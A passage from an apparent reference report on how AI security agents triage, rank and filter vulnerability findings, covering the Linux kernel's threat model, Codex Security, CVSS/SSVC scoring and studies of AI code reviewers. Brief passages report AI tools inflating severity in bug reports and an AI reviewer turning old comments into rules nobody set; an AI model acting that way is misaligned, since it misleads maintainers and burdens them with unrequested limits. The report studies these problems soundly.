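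The answer could differ for another principal. Many desktop systems mount a USB stick as soon as someone plugs it in, so the administrator never decides whether to trust it. The kernel's maintainers acknowledge that *distributions*, the complete operating systems built around the kernel, have their own threat models. Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote that the makers of Chrome OS definitely care about malicious USB devices and that attackers commonly use USB to break into the kernel. Tarreau replied that the document describes the kernel's current position, and that people could have valid reasons to disagree with it. An agent working for the makers of Chrome OS should start from their threat model, even though the code is the same.

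The agent also needs the current version of the document. In his patch of 9 May, Tarreau wrote that bugs from malicious images were "generally" not security bugs. The maintainers have since removed "generally" and explained that these bugs are excluded because mounting is privileged. They also narrowed one guarantee, which used to restrict every user without one named capability and now restricts only users with no elevated capabilities. An agent that relied on its training data might apply the old wording or have no information about the document.

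### Rules for reports from AI assistants

In *Security bugs*, the maintainers tell anyone who uses an AI assistant to have it read that file and the threat model first. They complain that many AI-generated reports show no understanding of the threat model and describe far-fetched theoretical consequences. They ask instead for verifiable facts, such as a particular capability that a bug lets any user gain.

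The assistant must write a plain-text report that gives the affected version, describes the problem and the conditions that trigger it, and includes either a reproducer or an account of the reproducer's status. If the reproducer doesn't work, the reporter should seriously doubt the finding. The maintainers also ask for a short summary at the top, because AI-generated reports tend to bury the important details.

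Reporters must treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, so secrecy would protect little. They should still keep the reproducer private unless a maintainer asks for it.

The maintainers advise reporting borderline cases privately, because they would rather sort through a doubtful report than miss a real vulnerability. As in the reporting rule given earlier, a small chance of something very serious can justify a check. But the maintainers also warn that ordinary bugs on the security list take time away from other reports, so an agent shouldn't call a case borderline when the document clearly settles it.

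These instructions are hard to follow together when an AI assistant finds a borderline bug. They conflict on whether to make the bug public or send it privately to the security team, and on whether the report should go to a public list or only to the maintainers. When the project accepted the patches, Tarreau wrote in *Documentation* that he disliked having the choice between public and private reporting spread over several sections and wanted to bring it together. Until the rules agree, an agent would do best to show the conflict to the person it is working for, since a private report can be made public later but not the reverse.

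Tarreau planned to make small improvements and observe their effects. The discussion doesn't include counts of misdirected reports from before and after the change. The kernel's document is therefore a good example of how to write a threat model for agents, but it doesn't yet show how much one helps.

### A threat model drafted by the agent

Few projects have maintainers who will write such a document by hand. OpenAI's Codex Security, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, writes the first draft itself. It began as Aardvark in October 2025 and was renamed in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. In July OpenAI published the code of a command-line version, but only approved customers could use the scanner behind it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*.

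Codex Security reads a repository and describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team can edit this description. The agent then uses it to search for vulnerabilities and rank them by their likely effect on the system. Where possible, it tries to reproduce each problem in an isolated environment before reporting it.

When OpenAI launched the research preview in March, it reported that during the earlier private beta it had cut the rate of findings that overstated severity by more than 90%. False positives (reports of problems that don't exist) fell by more than 50%. The first figure is more relevant here because exaggerated severity was the main fault in curl's November batch, while false positives are failures of correctness.

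We can't credit either improvement to the threat model alone, because OpenAI also improved the way users supplied context during the beta, and the product tests findings in isolation and learns from users' corrections. Testing in isolation requires no knowledge of the team's priorities, and it could explain much of the fall in false positives. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rates, so a 90% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. A fair test would run the same version of the product on the same repositories with and without the threat model.

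A draft based on code can record a mistake as a requirement. Zave and Jackson distinguish statements about how things are from statements about how someone wants them to be, and code is mainly evidence of how things are. If a developer forgot to require a login on an administration page, the draft might describe the page as open to the public, and the agent might then accept the missing login as intended. Someone on the team could easily correct this, but only if they read the draft.

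OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises teams to edit the draft threat model first when findings seem wrong. It recommends covering where untrusted input enters, which parts of the system trust each other, which data and actions are sensitive, and what the team wants reviewed first. Unlike the kernel's document, this list has no entry for attacks the team has decided not to defend against. Adding one would probably help a team that wants fewer irrelevant findings.

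*Security Threat Model*, a published copy of OpenAI's instructions for Codex, tells the agent to save a team's existing threat model unchanged, without expanding, summarising or reinterpreting it. This prevents the agent from adding priorities that nobody stated, as the AI reviewer at GA technologies did when it turned old comments into rules. But the agent will also preserve any mistakes or outdated information in the team's version.

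### Why no document is complete

On 9 June 2026, a month after Tarreau's patch, Askar Safin wrote to the kernel mailing list about the document's promise that users get a "fair share" of the machine's resources. He pointed out that if the scheduler, which divides processor time between programs, were not fair enough, someone could call that a security bug and report it in secret. Kroah-Hartman told him to use his best judgement and added that "this isn't a legal document" (Greg KH, 2026, *Documentation*).

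Safin then noted that on most systems an ordinary user can exhaust memory or start unlimited processes, although the document guarantees that such users can't make the system unresponsive in this way. Kroah-Hartman called that a problem for distributions, which set the limits. An agent that read only this guarantee would report the problem as a vulnerability, but the document later excludes problems that proper limits would prevent.

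Other questions had no answer in the document. Safin asked about a process that even a privileged process couldn't kill, and Kroah-Hartman said it sounded like a bug. He found it odd to worry about a user who could stop the machine from being suspended. He offered to consider such reports case by case, and described the document, which still contains the promise of a "fair share", as a starting point that would remove a huge number of obviously mistaken reports.

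In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explain why such gaps are unavoidable. Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are never complete, because people can't foresee every situation, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

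Incomplete contracts still work because people don't rely on the text alone. An employee whose job is to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Courts and customs supply the missing terms, and the employee knows roughly what they would be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a comparable way to fill gaps. Kroah-Hartman's advice to "be reasonable" depends on the same shared understanding. A language model's general knowledge of people may not fit a particular project.

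Adding rules helps only up to a point, because each one takes time to write and read and can go out of date. Economists who study incomplete contracts therefore also ask who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In the kernel project, the maintainers decide. An agent can apply the written rules where they are clear and pass doubtful cases to the maintainers, along with the wording that left it unsure. If the same doubt keeps coming up, the agent can propose a new rule, as Kroah-Hartman invited Safin to do.

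## Ranking, routing and filtering findings

Even with a good threat model, an agent can produce more findings than its principal has time to read. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some projects now get hundreds at once. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, the CVE programme will publish around 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by 29 October it had published more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025.

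*Triage* means sorting incoming items by urgency and destination when there is not time to treat them all alike. It often includes filtering, which removes some items altogether. A filter for truth removes false findings and requires information only about the code or the data. A filter for relevance also requires information about the principal, because it removes true findings that this principal doesn't need. Many studies of filters measure only how well they remove false findings.

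### How triage works

Hospitals have the most experience with triage. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment (level 1), then whether waiting would be dangerous (level 2). For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or X-rays, the patient will need. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Worrying vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

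The nurse works from quick observations and doesn't need a diagnosis. The levels also correspond to what the hospital will do next. An agent's categories should work the same way, because a label such as "medium" is of little use to a team that doesn't treat medium findings differently.

A triage nurse can rate a patient as more urgent than they are (over-triage) or less urgent (under-triage). *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) compared the urgency levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to Californian hospitals with the care that patients went on to receive. Nurses had over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. The imbalance is partly deliberate. The American College of Surgeons has advised trauma systems to keep under-triage below 5% and to tolerate over-triage of 25% to 35%, because a missed injury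 can kill a patient, which is worse than the expense of an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre.

The index picked out only 66% of the seriously ill patients. The 3.3% makes it look better than that because most patients are not seriously ill, so even a poor system would under-triage few patients overall. A team checking an agent's triage should likewise measure what share of the serious findings the agent ranked as serious, as well as how often it was right overall.

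How cautious to be depends on how much harm each of the two errors does, as in the reporting rule given earlier. If treating a finding as urgent takes 1 hour and missing an emergency loses 50, a 2% chance of an emergency is enough to justify treating the finding as urgent. Of every 50 borderline findings sent to the urgent queue, 49 will not be urgent, but the policy is still correct as long as someone has time to check them.

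*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the triage queues that Casey Ellis helped build at Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms. The designers wanted never to dismiss a real vulnerability, so they had a skilled person review every plausible report. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but the designers assumed that plausible but wrong reports would be rare.

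He cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue. Submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. But 24% of 10,000 is 2,400 reports, which take at least 2,400 hours a month, or full-time work for about 15 engineers. At a tenth of the volume, even a 42% share would have meant only 420 reports. These figures mostly concern whether the reported problems exist, so the hours spent on real problems that weren't worth fixing would be additional.

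### What excess warnings do to attention

The reporting rule treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but each unnecessary warning can also make people less likely to act on the next one. In medicine this is called *alert fatigue*, and researchers have studied it mainly in software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

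A doctor who overrides an alert may have read it and had a good reason, so high override rates don't prove alert fatigue. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) offers better evidence. Primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians were reacting to uninformative alerts rather than simply wearing out, although the study was observational.

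If people who read an agent's findings behave similarly, a true finding that the principal doesn't need takes time to read and also makes them less likely to act on the important finding below it. A second report of the same bug would be especially harmful, which is a good reason to remove duplicates before ranking. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for agents' reports, and it may be different for maintainers who can set a report aside for a week than for a doctor with a patient in the room.

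### Sending a finding somewhere else

Besides interrupting the principal or saying nothing, an agent can put a finding in the public list of bugs, add it to a weekly summary, send it to another team, or attach it to the code for whoever next edits that file. Similarly, a hospital nurse who puts a patient at level 5, the least urgent, doesn't send the patient home.

Curl's November batch shows why this often works better than deletion. The earlier example used invented values, in which a vulnerability is worth 20 hours to the project and an ordinary bug is worth 1. A report takes 3 hours to check as a vulnerability, or half an hour as a plainly labelled bug. Suppose an agent could identify the 36 ordinary bugs without error and still sent the other nine reports to the security team.

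| What happens to the 36 bugs | Hours spent checking | Hours gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent as vulnerabilities | 135 | 136 | 1 |
| Deleted | 27 | 100 | 73 |
| Sent to the ordinary bug list | 45 | 136 | 91 |

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the bugs out of the security queue, and sending them to the right place adds another 18 hours. Routing is also safer than deletion, because if the agent mistakes a real vulnerability for an ordinary bug, a maintainer may still recognise it on the bug list.

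However, sending a finding to a list that nobody opens is no better than deleting it, and can leave the agent's developers believing that someone received it. Some destinations are also risky, since attackers can see a vulnerability posted to a public list by mistake. If a finding would take longer to read than it is worth in every available channel, the agent should leave it out.

A hospital study supports matching the way a finding is delivered to its severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two medical centres that used the same database of dangerous drug combinations. The first interrupted doctors in the same way for every alert. The second blocked the most dangerous prescriptions, interrupted doctors for the middle group and displayed the rest without interrupting. Doctors at the second centre accepted all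 of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the first. That is weak evidence about attention, because doctors at the second centre could not proceed without changing the prescription. The middle group is a fairer comparison, and doctors accepted 29% of those alerts at the second centre and 10% at the first.

Software teams already have suitable channels for receiving findings. According to Microsoft's *beyond the benchmark advancing security at ai speed* (2026), confirmed findings from the company's vulnerability-hunting system, Codename MDASH, appear as alerts in GitHub's code scanning tool. Developers therefore see them in a place they already check.

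### Three ways to rank a vulnerability

An agent needs some way to rank its findings before it can choose a channel. Security teams have three well-known methods, which measure different things. In an invented example, a flaw in a file server lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of it, but the stranger has to tailor the attack by hand to each target. Attackers have already started using the flaw. Two organisations run this server. An ambulance service needs it to dispatch crews, and a museum keeps copies of its published brochures on it.

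The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, explain that its base score combines eight judgments. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. Three concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability. The eighth, called scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond the authority that controls the vulnerable component. When it doesn't, version 3.1 of the system uses these formulas:

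impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each letter or pair of letters stands for one judgment with a fixed weight. In the example, all three harms are high, with a weight of 0.56 each, so the impact is 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 2.22. The 0.44 reflects the need to tailor the attack. Their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 8.1, which counts as High.

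The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will be observed exploiting a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates this estimate daily. A score of 20% for this flaw would mean a 20% chance of an attack being observed anywhere, not specifically at the museum.

*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, is a decision tree that ends in an action rather than a score. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version with four questions:

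1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? Yes, actively.
2. Could an attacker automate the attack? No, because each target needs manual work.
3. How much control does the attacker get? Total.
4. How much do the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system? The answer is "high" for the ambulance service and "low" for the museum.

| Method | Ambulance service | Museum |
|---|---|---|
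| CVSS base score | 8.1 (High) | 8.1 (High) |
| EPSS | 20% | 20% |
| SSVC, CISA's tree | Act: fix as soon as possible | Track: fix in the usual update cycle |

The first two methods give both organisations the same answer because neither uses any information about them. CVSS has optional settings for how much an organisation needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the museum sets all three to "low", its score falls to 6.3 (Medium), while the ambulance service stays at 8.1 with all three set to "high". These settings improve on the base score, but they cover only the importance of a system's data and services, not the principal's role or available actions. SSVC includes both. Its original design has separate decision trees for the companies that write software, the organisations that run it and the coordinators who pass reports between them. The server's manufacturer, for example,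 would have to decide whether to write a fix, and would consider the safety of all its customers.

SSVC best matches this reference's definition of relevance, but it depends on someone answering the fourth question correctly. An agent that guessed "low" for the ambulance service would give disastrous advice. Since that one answer can change the action from "Track" to "Act", the fourth question is a good one to ask the principal.

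The three methods are also less helpful for something an agent has just discovered. EPSS covers only published vulnerabilities, so a new finding has no score. Until there is an attack or a public exploit, CISA's tree would rate even the ambulance service's flaw "Track*", which means watching it closely but fixing it on the usual schedule. None of the three methods tests whether a finding is correct, so that needs a separate check.

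### Models that keep too much

Language models can apply criteria like these to thousands of items, but there is still little research on how well they do it. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) found 23 studies that met their standards, seven of them on prioritisation. None tested whether human analysts could use the models' explanations. One study found that a model's severity judgments changed with the product and the other reports in the batch, so an agent may rank the same finding differently depending on which others it assesses at the same time.

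The most direct measurement of relevance comes from people who monitor security news. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 488 articles that analysts at a large technology company had sorted in their ordinary work. Analysts accept an article if it has enough usable information about a threat and its target to justify an investigation, which typically takes several hours. They can therefore reject an article that is entirely accurate.

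Four models read either a summary or the full text of each article. *Recall*, the share of wanted articles that a model accepted, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. *Precision*, the share of accepted articles that analysts wanted, was lower, at 0.27 to 0.40. The models then assigned priority scores, which matched the analysts' scores 55% to 60% of the time.

The published rates fit a set with 99 wanted articles. In a set of that size, GPT-4o, reading full articles, accepted all 99 wanted articles and about 227 unwanted ones. o3-mini, reading summaries, accepted 90 wanted articles and about 136 unwanted ones. It therefore missed nine wanted articles but left the analysts about 91 fewer unwanted articles to read, or about ten for each one it missed. Which model is better depends on how much a missed threat would harm the company, which the scores don't measure.

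The models were no more selective when given full articles instead of summaries. GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.36 with summaries to 0.30 with full articles. Training on the company's own security data, including analysts' past triage decisions, did not help either. The trained version of GPT-4o scored 0.34 with summaries and 0.27 with full articles. That training also covered several other tasks, so it is a weak test of whether a filter can learn from users' reactions. All four models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

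### Persuasive reports

Models also tend to rank findings too high when the accompanying text is alarming. Feng and colleagues collected 240 reports from Huntr, a site that pays outside researchers for vulnerabilities. The researcher and the software's owner had agreed on a CVSS severity rating for each report, and eight models tried to predict that rating from the report.

Without extra training, the best combination of model and prompt assigned the correct severity level to 49.6% of reports. A program that always answered "Medium" would have scored 39.2%. Every combination overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

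Random errors would add noise to a team's queue, but errors in one direction are worse because they fill the top of it. Feng and colleagues traced the errors to three habits, using a close reading of four reports:

- **Treating a possible consequence as a fact.** One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker might use this to plant a program. No data leaked, so the agreed rating for confidentiality was "none". Every model that gave a usable rating put it at "high".
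- **Confusing the amount of damage with its scope.** The CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises all of a computer's system files. It stays within one authority, because Word and the files come under the same operating system. Every model tested said that it crossed a boundary.
- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity.

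The third habit helps explain why the models missed nearly all the Low reports. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires a reason to think no worse attack exists. Reports seldom include such a reason, and researchers have little incentive to give one because bounties usually grow with severity.

Most of these models are several generations old, and Feng and colleagues tried a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. It calculated every score correctly. But one report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 when another copy of the model first rewrote the report to separate what the attacker gains from what the reporter claims.

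It isn't clear that 4.2 was the right score. Huntr's published score for this flaw is 8.1, while the US government's vulnerability database lists 3.5. The two sources' scores differed on three of the four reports, so some of what the study counts as error may be reasonable disagreement, though it is harder to explain the consistently upward direction of the errors that way.

This result concerns technical severity, which falls between truth and relevance. A model could rate the severity of every finding correctly and still send the museum an urgent warning about its brochures. But an agent that ranks its own finding from a dramatic description it wrote risks the same mistake. Ranking from the conditions and effects it demonstrated would be safer.

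### Removing only what a check can rule out

A model that keeps too many findings wastes time, but one that removes too many can hide a serious flaw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can confirm a bug by finding one way to trigger it, but has to rule out every way before it can dismiss a warning.

One example is a bug in an Android audio driver. The code checks that a number supplied by the user is no larger than 16, then uses it to fill a list with 16 places. But the program stores the number in 64 bits when it checks it and in 32 bits when it uses it. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16, but it becomes 17 when cut down to 32 bits, so the program writes past the end of the list. An earlier AI filter and a human reviewer had both missed the bug.

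Their system, EVIDENT, doesn't let the language model make the final decision. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary scanning tool reports a possible error and the path that the dangerous value takes through the code.
2. The language model writes a small test program containing the relevant code and the conditions it needs to run.
3. EVIDENT checks that the model hasn't accidentally excluded the bug, for example by limiting the user's number to between 0 and 16.
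4. A conventional analysis tool considers all the values the number could take. EVIDENT removes the warning only if this tool shows that the error can't occur in the test program.

EVIDENT keeps a warning if any step fails or remains inconclusive. The researchers tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, made up of 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With each of four language models, it removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Filters that left the decision to the language model removed some confirmed bugs with every model tested.

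With GPT-5.5, those filters were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT, but they lost 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. They scored higher because accuracy gives equal weight to a removed false alarm and a lost bug. By these figures, they removed at most two extra false alarms for each bug they lost. If a false alarm takes an hour to dismiss, a team would save at most two hours for each real kernel bug it lost.

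Losing none of 40 bugs is encouraging but doesn't prove that the system never loses any. A filter that loses 7% of bugs would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40. The checks in step 3 look for common mistakes in the test program, but they can't guarantee that it preserves every route to the bug.

EVIDENT filters warnings only by whether they are correct. It assumes that an attacker controls any input the scanning tool marked as untrusted, and it doesn't check whether an attack would succeed from start to finish. Many of the warnings it keeps could therefore be real errors that the driver's maintainers would exclude under their threat model.

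An agent can apply the same caution to relevance, although no analysis tool can prove that a principal doesn't need a finding. It could remove a finding only when a written exclusion clearly covers it, and send uncertain ones to a channel that demands less attention. For example, the kernel's threat model excludes attacks that need root access, so an agent could take a crash that only root can cause out of the security queue. Its own impression that a bug "seems minor" would justify ranking the bug lower, but not deleting it.

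### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, piloted a more labour-intensive approach. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) reports that the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

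The filtering began inside MDASH, the system that did the scanning. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a series of specialised agents that scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains. The last step is meant to separate practical vulnerabilities from theoretical ones, so it does somewhat more than check whether findings are correct.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 商傳媒, describes a trial in which GitHub's security team removed reports of known problems. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project on average.

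An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, reading 99 reports takes about 50 to 99 hours, while reading even 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The researchers' work therefore probably saved the maintainers far more time than it took, although the maintainers would never have read every raw finding and would more likely have stopped looking.

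By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer's decision to fix a vulnerability is better evidence that it matters to them than their agreement that it is real. But the reports included suggested fixes, and a maintainer may accept a ready-made fix for a problem they wouldn't have spent an afternoon fixing themselves. Some of the other 44 vulnerabilities may also have mattered to maintainers who hadn't got to them yet.

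These numbers also don't show how much of the reduction came from removing false findings and duplicates rather than true findings that the projects didn't need. Checking whether the process discarded anything important would take an audit of the removed findings. The pilot had no comparison group that received unfiltered findings or reports without fixes, so it can't separate the benefit of fewer reports from the benefit of help with them. One of Netty's maintainers thought help was scarcer, because finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time.

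## Learning from which findings people act on

The maintainers in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot never listed their priorities, but they fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, which gives some evidence of what those priorities were. An agent can use such reactions to predict which new findings the same people will want. The usual measure of these reactions is the *acceptance rate*, the share of reported findings that the principal acts on or marks as useful. Software companies tracked it long before language models could review code, and they learned that it depends on much more than the finding itself.

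### Letting developers define a false alarm

*Static analysis* tools look for likely mistakes in a program's code without running it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google ran about 30 such tools on every code change and posted the results as review comments. People used "false positive" in two ways: tool writers meant an incorrect report, while developers meant any report they did not want to see. Google adopted the developers' meaning and counted a warning as an *effective false positive* if the user chose not to act on it, even if the warning was true. A Google book on the Abseil website explains that developers react to correct but unimportant warnings just as they do to wrong ones.

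Each warning came with buttons. A reviewer could click "Please fix", the author could apply a suggested fix, and either could click "Not useful". Google then calculated a rate for each tool:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

A tool whose "Not useful" rate reached 10% went on probation, and Google might switch it off above 25%. The overall rate was about 5%. But on an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, which drew only 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the findings concerned unchanged lines and didn't appear in the review, and Google couldn't measure how many of the others anyone saw. It therefore left inaction out of the rate, even though it defined inaction as rejection.

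People may also reject a correct finding because they misunderstand it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article, describes a check on calls to a text-formatting function, which accepted only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, a developer clicked "Not useful" and complained that the check was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the warning to state the rule. A model trained on those clicks would have wrongly learned that developers didn't care about the error.

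The same article reports that Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs during one week in 2009. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix, so agents should record "filed" and "fixed" as separate reactions.

Facebook, now Meta, found that when a finding arrives and who receives it could matter even more than its wording. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its Infer tool every night on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. Developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% were false. When the team had Infer comment on new code changes during review instead, the fix rate rose to over 70%. Developers explained that they were already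 thinking about that code, and that the comment usually reached the person who had introduced the problem.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the nightly runs covered old code and the review comments covered new problems. Serious mistakes in old code have often been found already. When Google surveyed its developers, they judged 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code they had already submitted. Even so, an agent that learned only from Infer's nightly lists would have concluded that Facebook's developers wanted almost nothing it could find. An agent should therefore record when, where and to whom it sent each finding, and compare reactions only between findings it delivered in similar ways.

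### From reactions to a filter

To turn reactions into a filter, a developer has to choose a signal to record, the *features* that describe each finding, a model that predicts the signal from the features, and a threshold for sending a finding. Two companies that make AI code reviewers have explained their choices and reported their own results.

*How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Choi, 2024) describes the problem at Greptile, a company Choi co-founded. Greptile's reviewer left as many as 10 comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and developers began to ignore them all. The company checked later versions of the code to see which comments developers had addressed. It classed about 19% of comments as good, 2% as wrong and 79% as "nits", meaning they were true but the developer didn't care about them.

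Greptile first tried changing the instructions to the model, but this removed important comments along with the nits. Adding examples of good and bad comments made things worse, because the model copied their superficial features. The company then had a model rate each comment's severity from 1 to 10 and dropped anything below 7, but the ratings were nearly random. Current models may rate severity better, but they would still need to be given each team's standard, since Choi found that teams disagreed about what counted as a nit.

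The method that worked compares each new comment with the team's reactions to earlier ones:

1. Greptile converts the comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. It measures how close this embedding is to those of past comments that the team addressed, upvoted or downvoted.
3. It blocks the comment if at least three different downvoted comments are close enough, unless at least three upvoted ones are too.
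4. It posts everything else.

Within two weeks, the share of comments that existing users addressed rose from 19% to over 55%. If developers had kept addressing the same comments as before, the filter would have had to remove about 65 of every 100 comments, and none of the 19 they addressed, to produce this rise. Choi doesn't say how many comments it removed or how many of those were good. Developers may also have read the comments more carefully once there were fewer of them, which would be a benefit but wouldn't show that the filter had chosen well.

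Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, adapted ModernBERT, a small open language model, to rank review comments. It trained the model on more than 53,000 comments on its own code to predict, from a comment's text alone, whether the code's author would later change the line the comment was attached to. The model gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to lead to a change, and the reviewer posts only comments above a threshold, which Atlassian chose by trying different values on different users. Atlassian reports that 40% to 45% of posted comments led to a change, close to the 45% it measured for human reviewers.

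The model's only input is the comment, so it gives "add error handling here" the same score in a prototype as in a payment service. Line changes are also an imprecise signal, since developers change lines for many reasons. Atlassian could correct for this by measuring how often similar lines change when nobody comments on them. If 15% did (an invented figure), the comments would account for only about 25 of the 40 percentage points.

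The reporting rule given earlier also applies to choosing a threshold. In an invented example, a reviewer has 100 possible comments. Each takes 5 minutes to read, and each one the team acts on saves it 20 minutes.

| Post comments that score above | Posted | Acted on | Acceptance rate | Minutes saved after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (post all) | 100 | 36 | 36% | 220 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 33 | 47% | 310 |
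| 0.4 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 280 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 180 |

The highest threshold gives the best acceptance rate and the smallest saving. A comment is worth posting here if the team has more than a 25% chance of acting on it (5 minutes divided by 20), so a threshold of 0.2 is the best of the four. Using the acceptance rate as a training reward would cause the same problem.

A small team may not produce enough reactions to train any model. An agent can then start from the average for other teams and adjust it gradually:

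estimated acceptance = (k × average elsewhere + number accepted here) ÷ (k + number reported here)

The constant k sets how many local reactions it takes to outweigh the average. If other teams accept 30% of comments about documentation, k is 10, and this team has ignored all five it received, the estimate falls only to 20%. Greptile's requirement of three downvotes is a simpler way to avoid overreacting to one annoyed developer.

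### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Academic researchers have measured reactions to several products in public projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 projects. Every comment had received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion. The replies also gave reasons for the 17,500 rejections:

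| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the imperfect code on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write it another way | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the issue | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling, and the developer replied that none was intended while the code was a prototype. Lin and colleagues call the last two groups invalid, along with the false alarms. In this report's terms, though, most comments in the last four groups were probably correct findings that the developer didn't need. Those four groups make up 57% of rejections and 32% of all comments that got a reply. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.1 assigned nearly all the labels, after agreeing well with people on a sample of 297, but they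 are still the closest thing to a count of unneeded correct findings in everyday code review.

Between September 2023 and September 2025, the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month. The share of rejections that came from developers' own intentions and preferences also rose, by about 0.3 percentage points a month. CodeRabbit seems to have improved faster at describing code than at understanding what developers wanted. The study is independent of CodeRabbit, but one of its authors, Kla Tantithamthavorn, is the first author of *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026), an evaluation of Atlassian's competing product that Zhang and colleagues cite.

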